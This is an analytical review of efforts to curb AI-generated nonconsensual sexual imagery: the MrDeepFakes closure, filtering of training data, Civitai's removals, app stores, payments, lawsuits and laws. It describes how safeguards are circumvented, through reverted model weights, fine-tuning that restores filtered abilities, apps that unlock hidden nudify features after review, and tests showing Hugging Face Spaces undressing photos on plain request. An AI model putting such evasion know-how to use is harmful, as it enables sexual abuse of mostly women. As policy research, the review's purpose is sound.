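| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
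| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The extra posts equal about half the average weekly total for the deepfake category on Website A, a third on 4chan, and a little over a tenth for the "AI-generated" category on Website B.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mainly displaced the activity and did not suppress it. The evidence that it did not suppress the activity is stronger than the evidence that it displaced it. If the vote and the closure had frightened people who post fakes, these categories should have fallen below their estimates. Only "Celebrities" did, and not by an unusual amount.

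The study provides less evidence about the Act itself, because the vote was a signal that a law was coming and the parts requiring platforms to remove images were not yet in force. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, quoted by 404 Media, similarly thought it was too early to judge the effect of removal laws in several countries.

### Did the closure cause the increases?

Five of the seven series came first in their placebo tests. If every category were equally likely to come first, the expected number would be about 0.26. The seven series aren't independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Something made these categories grow faster than the rest of their sites, though it may not have been the vote or the closure.

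Posts on Website A began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, and the people who came then can't have been displaced by another site's closure in May. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis as if the event had happened on 16 March, a deadline for websites under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average difference hardly changed, at 762.7 posts a week, but R rose from 79.1 to 634.9. Moving the date removes the weeks of early growth from the "before" period, so the mix fits that period much better, as one would expect if the real change came in March. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. People might have moved early to Website A because it seems to ignore requests to remove material.

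The 4chan result has a different problem because the whole site was offline from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote. Both the requests board and its estimate took until about 19 May to return to their earlier trend, so the first weeks after the event also reflect the recovery. A backlog of requests might explain a brief surge, but the board stayed above its estimate long after that. Only ten boards were suitable for the placebo test, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached this minimum, but no increase on 4chan, however large, could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

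Users of Website B choose their own labels, so some of the rise in "AI-generated" posts may have come from people who stopped using "Celebrities" or "Fakes", perhaps because those labels had begun to look risky. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge this possibility. The "AI-generated" category can also include pictures of people who don't exist. Its posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose steeply for a month. That rise came rather late if it was caused by users who had lost their site on 5 May, although the number of new contributors did increase straight away.

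The most serious alternative explanation is that AI tools were improving. A better image or video model makes fakes easier to produce but doesn't help someone share ordinary amateur photographs, so it would raise the deepfake series and leave the comparison series unchanged, as displacement would. The deepfake category would also rank first in the placebo test, because the test detects unusual growth without identifying its cause. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concede that they can't rule out other influences, but they don't examine this one.

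Some evidence suggests that better tools increased misuse. Realistic open video models had become available by 2025, and Indicator reports that one of the best-known nudify websites had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. This doesn't prove that better tools were responsible, because some of the growth could have come from former MrDeepFakes users. However, a nudify website is a poor replacement for the video library and discussion forum that MrDeepFakes offered.

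The number of new contributors on Website A also looks too large to be explained by displacement alone. An extra 111.2 a week over 23 weeks adds up to about 2,560, while MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 uploaders in its first five and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the study counts someone as newly active after any gap of two months, so it can count one person more than once, and people who had only watched videos on MrDeepFakes may have started posting elsewhere. Even so, most of the newcomers were probably not regular uploaders from the closed site.

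Researchers could test whether any increase in deepfake pornography on other sites came from MrDeepFakes users moving there or from better tools. Better tools should also increase AI-generated pornography of invented people, but the closure of MrDeepFakes gave nobody a reason to move that material. It would therefore be a much better comparison than ordinary pornography. Researchers could also check how many of MrDeepFakes' public usernames appeared on the other sites after May 2025. Some people change their usernames when they move, but sellers with a reputation have a reason to keep theirs.

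### What disappeared with the site

A full account would also subtract what the closure removed:

net change = activity gained elsewhere − activity lost on the closed site

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured part of the first term and none of the second. After May 2025, nobody could watch MrDeepFakes' tens of thousands of videos on the site. Some people must have saved and reposted copies, but it is unlikely that all the videos reappeared somewhere as easy to find. Indicator counts the closure as progress in limiting the spread of fakes, but notes that they were as easy to make as ever. That progress could matter to a woman whose name had led strangers to a page of fake videos, even if the number of new fakes kept rising.

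Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also argue that the activity grew overall, because each of the three sites had more activity in one year than MrDeepFakes had in its lifetime. The units are too different to compare well, since a post on Website A may contain a single picture or a link, while a video on MrDeepFakes could take days of computing. Their figures for MrDeepFakes come from Han and colleagues' data, which stop in November 2023 and leave out the site's last year and a half.

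### Evidence from other banned communities

Research on other closures gives mixed results, partly because studies have measured different platforms. According to the review by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, some studies of bans on Reddit and Twitter found less activity and less abusive language on the platform that imposed the ban. Studies that followed the banned groups often found them active elsewhere, in places with weaker moderation or less public attention. These findings are compatible, because a platform can become less abusive while the people it removed continue elsewhere. The total effect depends on how many of them do.

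The closest parallel may be FOSTA and SESTA, the 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking. Two large websites for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of the laws' passage. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary, Zeng, Danaher and Smith found that advertisements and visits to sites outside American jurisdiction rose significantly within months, with no apparent effect on arrests for prostitution or violence against women. Their study has an advantage over the research on deepfakes because it looked for changes in harm as well as in online activity.

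Unlike most of these groups, deepfake communities needed more than a place to talk. People exchanging political insults can do so wherever they can post, but people making face swaps also needed software, pictures and instructions. Closing their forum could therefore take away these resources as well as the meeting place. That loss was probably greater in 2018, when the programs were difficult to use and few people could explain them. By May 2025, someone who had never learned to use DeepFaceLab could upload a single photograph to a nudify website.

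## Which limits on models, app stores, payments and toolmakers had an effect?

Only two of these limits have a measured result. After Stability AI filtered adult pictures out of its training data, people shared 186 sexual versions of the resulting model, compared with 37,075 of its predecessor. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and a reporter soon found about a tenth as many such models on another site. For app stores, advertising, payments and new laws, most figures count what a company removed or what a legislature passed, so it is hard to tell whether people made fewer fakes.

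### Filtering the training data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version. The company said it had used an automatic filter to remove adult content from the training pictures. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the altered versions of each generation of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. They report how many were tagged as sexual and the ratio of those to the rest. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

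| Generation | Adult content filtered out? | Sexual models | Other models | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August 2022) | Hardly | 37,075 | About 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November 2022) | Yes | 186 | About 930 | 17% |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not reported | 19,015 | About 28,000 | 41% |

Between the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, the number of sexual models fell by 99.5% and the number of other models fell by almost 99%. People avoided Stable Diffusion 2 for nearly every purpose, and the filter may be only one reason. Users also complained that the model was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, and Kamachee and colleagues say changes in its design may have contributed. The filter most clearly explains the fall in the sexual share of models, from a third to a sixth. It may explain more if the hobbyists who wanted sexual pictures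 also built tools for everybody else. One Reddit user wrote that the community had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual pictures.

The filter probably did little to reduce abuse overall. A filtered model can do that only if people have no equally good unfiltered one. In 2022 they had one, because the first version's weights were still available, and people went back to version 1.5 or never stopped using it. Stability AI then seems to have trained on sexual material again for SDXL, although Kamachee and colleagues infer this partly from how people used the model.

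Filters also don't always prevent misuse. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet Wan became the most popular open model for sexual videos. Alibaba didn't answer questions about its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed a lot of material or users restored the ability by fine-tuning.

Researchers are trying to make this retraining harder. "Unlearning" methods adjust a finished model so that it loses a particular ability, but with most of them, a cleverly worded request or a little fine-tuning brings the ability back. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method that, in laboratory tests, resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual pictures while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. None of the ten developers of popular open video models mentioned any such safeguard in their technical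 reports. A determined person can also train for longer than 2,500 steps, and one such person can supply everyone else. These safeguards would therefore be much more useful if the sites that host models removed the retrained copies.

Changing a licence has even less effect once people have the weights. Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in Civitai's image generator. People who ran copies at home could keep using them as before.

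### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Pressure from payment companies changed Civitai's rules when critical press coverage had not. In April 2025, the site banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped users from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Despite these concessions, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would stop taking credit cards on 23 May.

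The day before that deadline, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also blamed new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause.

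Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Volunteers had started saving copies before the deletions. A 404 Media reporter searched Hugging Face for copies using the researchers' list and found more than 5,000 (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

About one deleted model in ten was therefore available again within a couple of months. The true share may have been higher, because the volunteers were still uploading and some copies may have been on other sites. The volunteers presumably saved the popular models first, but downloads on Civitai had been spread over thousands of models, so a tenth of them probably didn't serve most of the demand. The copies were also harder to find. Casual Civitai users had to know where else to look, and the copies on Hugging Face had uninformative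 names and didn't appear in a search for an actress's name.

People who had already downloaded a model kept it. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer sexual images of real women after the ban.

Hugging Face left some of the copies up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company took down only some of the models that Transformer's journalist had sent it.

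In a wider count, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026, *Monet*) searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules restrict. The number grew most in April 2025, when 62% of the new entries were on a site that archives other sites' models. Of those, 79% dated from 24 April, the day after Civitai's first policy change. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

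These two figures aren't good evidence of whether Civitai's ban on real people had an effect. Only 935 of the models in the study (3.9%) depicted real people, and many of the rest depicted copyrighted cartoon characters or imaginary women. The ban also came late in May. And because the researchers were still updating their data a year later, Civitai's totals would leave out anything it had deleted before they looked. The jump on 24 April is more informative, but it shows that somebody copied the models, not that their makers left Civitai.

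Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models stayed available after the original site banned them. They traced 3,820 archived files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. That is few enough for a host to police, though the volunteers could open new accounts.

### Can payment companies stop the trade?

The pressure on Civitai worked because the company was a conventional business with investors and paying members it could lose. Payment restrictions do less against sellers who can take money in other ways. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review earlier research and conclude that such restrictions have had limited deterrent effects, because sites and creators switch to obscure advertising networks, cryptocurrency or sales elsewhere. One of their examples is Civitai, which turned to cryptocurrency after it lost its card processor.

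Some sales had moved off the hosting sites anyway. Wang and colleagues describe a group of 668 models on three sites that served as advertisements for a service that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. When a payment company puts pressure on a host, it doesn't affect sellers who collect their money elsewhere.

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others, asking them to actively look for sellers of fake nudes and refuse them service. Ding and colleagues quote the letter but do not report a result. The following winter, ISD found that card payments were still reaching nudify services through cryptocurrency firms.

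Payment companies can also misjudge what is harmful. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe served sites that people used to make sexual images of others without consent, while it turned away sex workers and the rest of the adult industry.

### Testing Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demonstration pages where visitors can run a model in the browser. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). This review found checks on the finished pictures in 3% of the Spaces and checks on users' requests in none. The researchers then asked the model behind each of nine leading image-editing Spaces, in plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did.

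Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. Visitors got an error message instead of a picture, and the researchers kept the text of their requests. Of 1,081 requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the people targeted, 95% were women.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. But it could equally be too high for Hugging Face as a whole. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse most requests like these, so users they have refused have a reason to try unfamiliar tools. Visitors who got an error may also have sent the same request several times in different words. The researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so nobody knows how many people were involved. They also couldn't tell which pictures showed real people.

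Only 3.6% of the requests concerned someone recognisable. Civitai's ban had mostly removed models of celebrities and internet personalities, and an editing tool that works from one photograph doesn't need a model of the person. This change in technology may have made the ban less important within a year.

In a letter for the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its reported claim that it could not filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded with a prototype, described in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), that gives a Space a test photograph, then checks whether the result is sexual and whether it still shows the same face. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces at the time ran on software that a program can operate automatically. Their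 system found several Spaces that would undress anyone.

They give no error rates, and the method would miss tools that draw celebrities without a photograph. Still, the method partly answers the company's objection. Hugging Face may be unable to inspect every picture its visitors make, but it could test the popular tools regularly and take down those that fail.

### App stores

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates large technology companies, has published two very different totals for nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Ding and colleagues cite the January figures, while the October figures come from TTP's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026).

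| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found | 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's | 135 across both |
| Downloads | 705 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue | $117 million | $3.9 billion |

Revenue can't plausibly have grown 33-fold in nine months. For the October study, TTP searched for 14 terms, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and tested the first 15 apps for each. A general-purpose editor can fail such a test, and all its downloads and revenue then count toward the total. The average app on the list had about 41 million downloads. Much of the $3.9 billion must come from people who paid to edit ordinary pictures and videos. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), a campaigner, names Grok as an example of these apps and writes that Apple and Google made the $3.9 billion. That figure is the apps' revenue, of which the stores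 get a share.

TTP's other findings don't depend on that total. It used four accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, and all four could download dozens of apps that undressed people or put them in sexual videos. The stores had blocked searches for obvious words such as "nudify", but other searches led to the same kind of app. Both stores also showed the accounts advertisements for some of these apps. One reason the apps were available to a child's account is that the stores base age ratings on the developer's description.

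Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the January report, and Google suspended more after the October one. But TTP easily found 135 apps in the autumn, so evidently new ones had replaced those removed or the stores had missed some. Removed apps also kept working on phones that already had them.

In July 2026, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, wrote to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. His legal argument was new. He accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales, TechSpot reported, because they process the apps' payments and keep part of the money. If courts accept this argument, the companies would have a financial reason to look for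 such apps before somebody else reports them.

Apple changed its rules in October, three days after TTP asked it for comment. The new guidelines explicitly ban apps that make intimate images without consent and tighten the rules on hidden features. Apple says it already prohibited nudify apps, so the wording matters less than how often the company checks apps. It is too early to measure the effect of the new rules.

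### Disguised apps and advertisements

A case from November shows why frequent checks matter. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, summarises an investigation by WIRED and AI Forensics into a single network. Its apps were presented as tools for making pet portraits or learning languages. After installation, each one contacted a server that controlled whether it displayed the advertised features or a sexual image generator. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. A review before publication can't catch such a change, so the store has to test the app again later, preferably after reaching it through one of its advertisements, since the researchers suspected that clicking one helped unlock the hidden part.

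The 27 related apps that the researchers found in Google's store in September had just over 350,000 downloads combined, or about 13,000 each. They are a poor sample of the market because their operator treated apps as disposable. Still, the gap between 13,000 and the average of 41 million in TTP's October count is another sign that popular general-purpose apps dominate TTP's total.

Google had removed most of the 27 apps before WIRED contacted it, and Apple removed 19 apps afterwards. Meta, whose platforms carried the advertisements, acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and about 15,000 pages linked to the network, and barred 209 apps from advertising. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its investigation.

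Ding and colleagues cite a June 2025 report by Indicator that Meta was also suing the company behind one network of nudify services. The suit didn't stop other operators, who were buying thousands of advertisements 17 months later. Meta's removal figures are large, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the advertisements before and after. If a network opens new accounts quickly, the number of removals will be high even if its audience never shrinks.

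Search engines have also come under pressure. In 2023, the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When she combined a name with the word "deepfake", 99.69% of the searches returned a site for sexual deepfakes on the first page. The 47 attorneys general also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to complain that searches for undressing tools led straight to them, without a warning. In ISD's data, unpaid search results accounted for a quarter of visits to the ten busiest sites. Even perfect filtering of search results would therefore leave most visits unaffected at first, though it might reduce them later, because regular visitors may have first found the site through a search.

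### San Francisco's lawsuits

Chiu's office has the clearest record of results in court. In August 2024 it sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024), the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Victims would struggle to bring such a case themselves because a fake nude carries no mark showing which website made it.

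In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney announced the first judgment (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). One company, which allegedly ran two sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating any website that creates nonconsensual deepfake pornography. By February 2026, the office had sued the operators of 22 services, according to Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026).

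Ten websites closed, but the market barely changed. Traffic to the ten leading sites that Indicator follows rose by 4% over a six-month period that included the announcement. The rise is small enough to suggest that the closed sites' visitors didn't all move to the leading ones. The others may have gone to smaller or newer sites, or given up. The penalty was less than 0.3% of Indicator's estimate of what the undressing websites earn, so an operator who expects to be sued eventually may still find the business worthwhile. The permanent ban probably matters more, at least to people whom an American court can reach.

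Other officials have started to sue makers of general-purpose tools. According to Sherman, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026 over its handling of sexualised images made with Grok.

### What the laws cover

The Take It Down Act is the only American federal law aimed at these images. It punishes people who publish them. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report, a duty the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The law doesn't cover making an image that nobody publishes, or supplying the tools used to make one.

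Quick removal can limit how many people see an image, but the victim has to discover it first. The best measure of the law would be the share of reports that led to removal in time. As a baseline, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on any of the three websites they studied up to September 2025, eight months before the duty began.

The table lists the five state laws that Ding and colleagues found to deal explicitly with technology companies, and one that Minnesota passed in May 2026.

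| State law | Who has to do something | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Social media platforms | They must give users a way to report fake sexual images |
| New York, 2024 | Websites | A court can order them to remove an image permanently |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Anyone who makes, shares or has the tool | An offence, if the tool was designed for making such images |
| Arkansas, 2025 | Providers and developers of image generators | The state can sue if people used the tool this way and it lacked reasonable safeguards |
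| Texas, 2025 | People who make the images | An offence, with an exemption for some providers and developers |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Owners of websites, apps and other services | They must not let users undress people in pictures, or do it for them |

The laws of California and New York apply only after somebody has shared an image. Tennessee and Arkansas regulate toolmakers but use different tests. A photo editor that can also undress people probably isn't "designed" for it, so Tennessee's law might not apply, while Arkansas could sue if the developer had taken no precautions. Minnesota's law depends on what a service lets people do, regardless of its purpose. That seems better suited to disguised apps, whose developers would claim they designed them for something else, such as pet portraits. Ding and colleagues think the law doesn't cover the underlying models, so it may not apply to a developer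 who only publishes weights.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has used the Online Safety Act to demand information from 4chan and from one of the two pornography forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. Britain has also taken steps to ban nudify apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

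The European Union has gone furthest against toolmakers. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026, once the Council, which represents the member governments, had formally adopted it, so nobody could yet have measured its effect.

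Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, raises the objection that a ban on apps will miss tools like those on Hugging Face. The part about safeguards may answer this objection, because a Space that undresses a woman on a plain request has almost no safeguards. Enforcement could still be difficult, because the person who put the tool online may be an anonymous volunteer with no money. The regulator would then have to argue that Hugging Face is responsible for a stranger's program.

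### Is it worth making abuse harder?

A measure doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Suppose N people used a tool before it closed, and a share s of them found a substitute. The measure then stopped

N × (1 − s)

of them. Most of the disagreement is about s, which none of these studies measured.

Kamachee and colleagues expect it to be well below 1. Many of the people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little skill, who may act on impulse and give up if the first few attempts fail. Kamachee and colleagues compare the problem to piracy. In one study they cite, removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone determined could still find the pirated copies. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute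 and might search harder. But the piracy study still shows that many people won't go to much trouble for something they want only casually.

They add that if the first good model in a new field comes without safeguards, a community forms around altering it, writes guides and produces thousands of adapters, which make abuse easier for the next person. Such a community formed around Stable Diffusion 1 but not around version 2.

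One argument that these limits had little effect is that people found substitutes. People went back to an older version of Stable Diffusion, volunteers copied Civitai's models, and one operator replaced its apps as fast as the stores removed them. Activity on other sites also rose after MrDeepFakes closed, although better tools may explain much of that. When a substitute is free and easy to reach, nearly all the blocked activity may move to it. That probably happened with nudify websites throughout this period, but much less with models of lesser-known people after Civitai's ban. ElevenLabs' small fee for voice cloning and the limits on Grok's replies fall in between, since both deterred casual users more than determined ones.

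The limits also affected people who did nothing wrong. Civitai's ban applied to every depiction of a real person, including pictures suitable for children. Two of the deleted models showed Vladimir Putin, and people may well have wanted those for satire. Some adults make sexual pictures of themselves or of consenting partners, and American courts might treat that as protected speech. A model that can draw consensual nudes has nearly the same abilities as one that can draw nonconsensual ones, so filtering the training data removes both abilities.

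Researchers and independent developers rely on open weights, so they would lose something too. Kamachee and colleagues accept this and don't propose banning open models. They note that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for a university group than for Alibaba.

Some of these measures affect far more people than others. Filtering the training data affects everyone who uses the model, and Civitai's ban affected everyone who wanted a picture of a real person. A check like AI Forensics' prototype is much narrower, because it looks for tools that keep the face in a photograph and remove the clothes. It would flag a tool that somebody uses on their own photographs, but not one that only draws nudes of people who don't exist.
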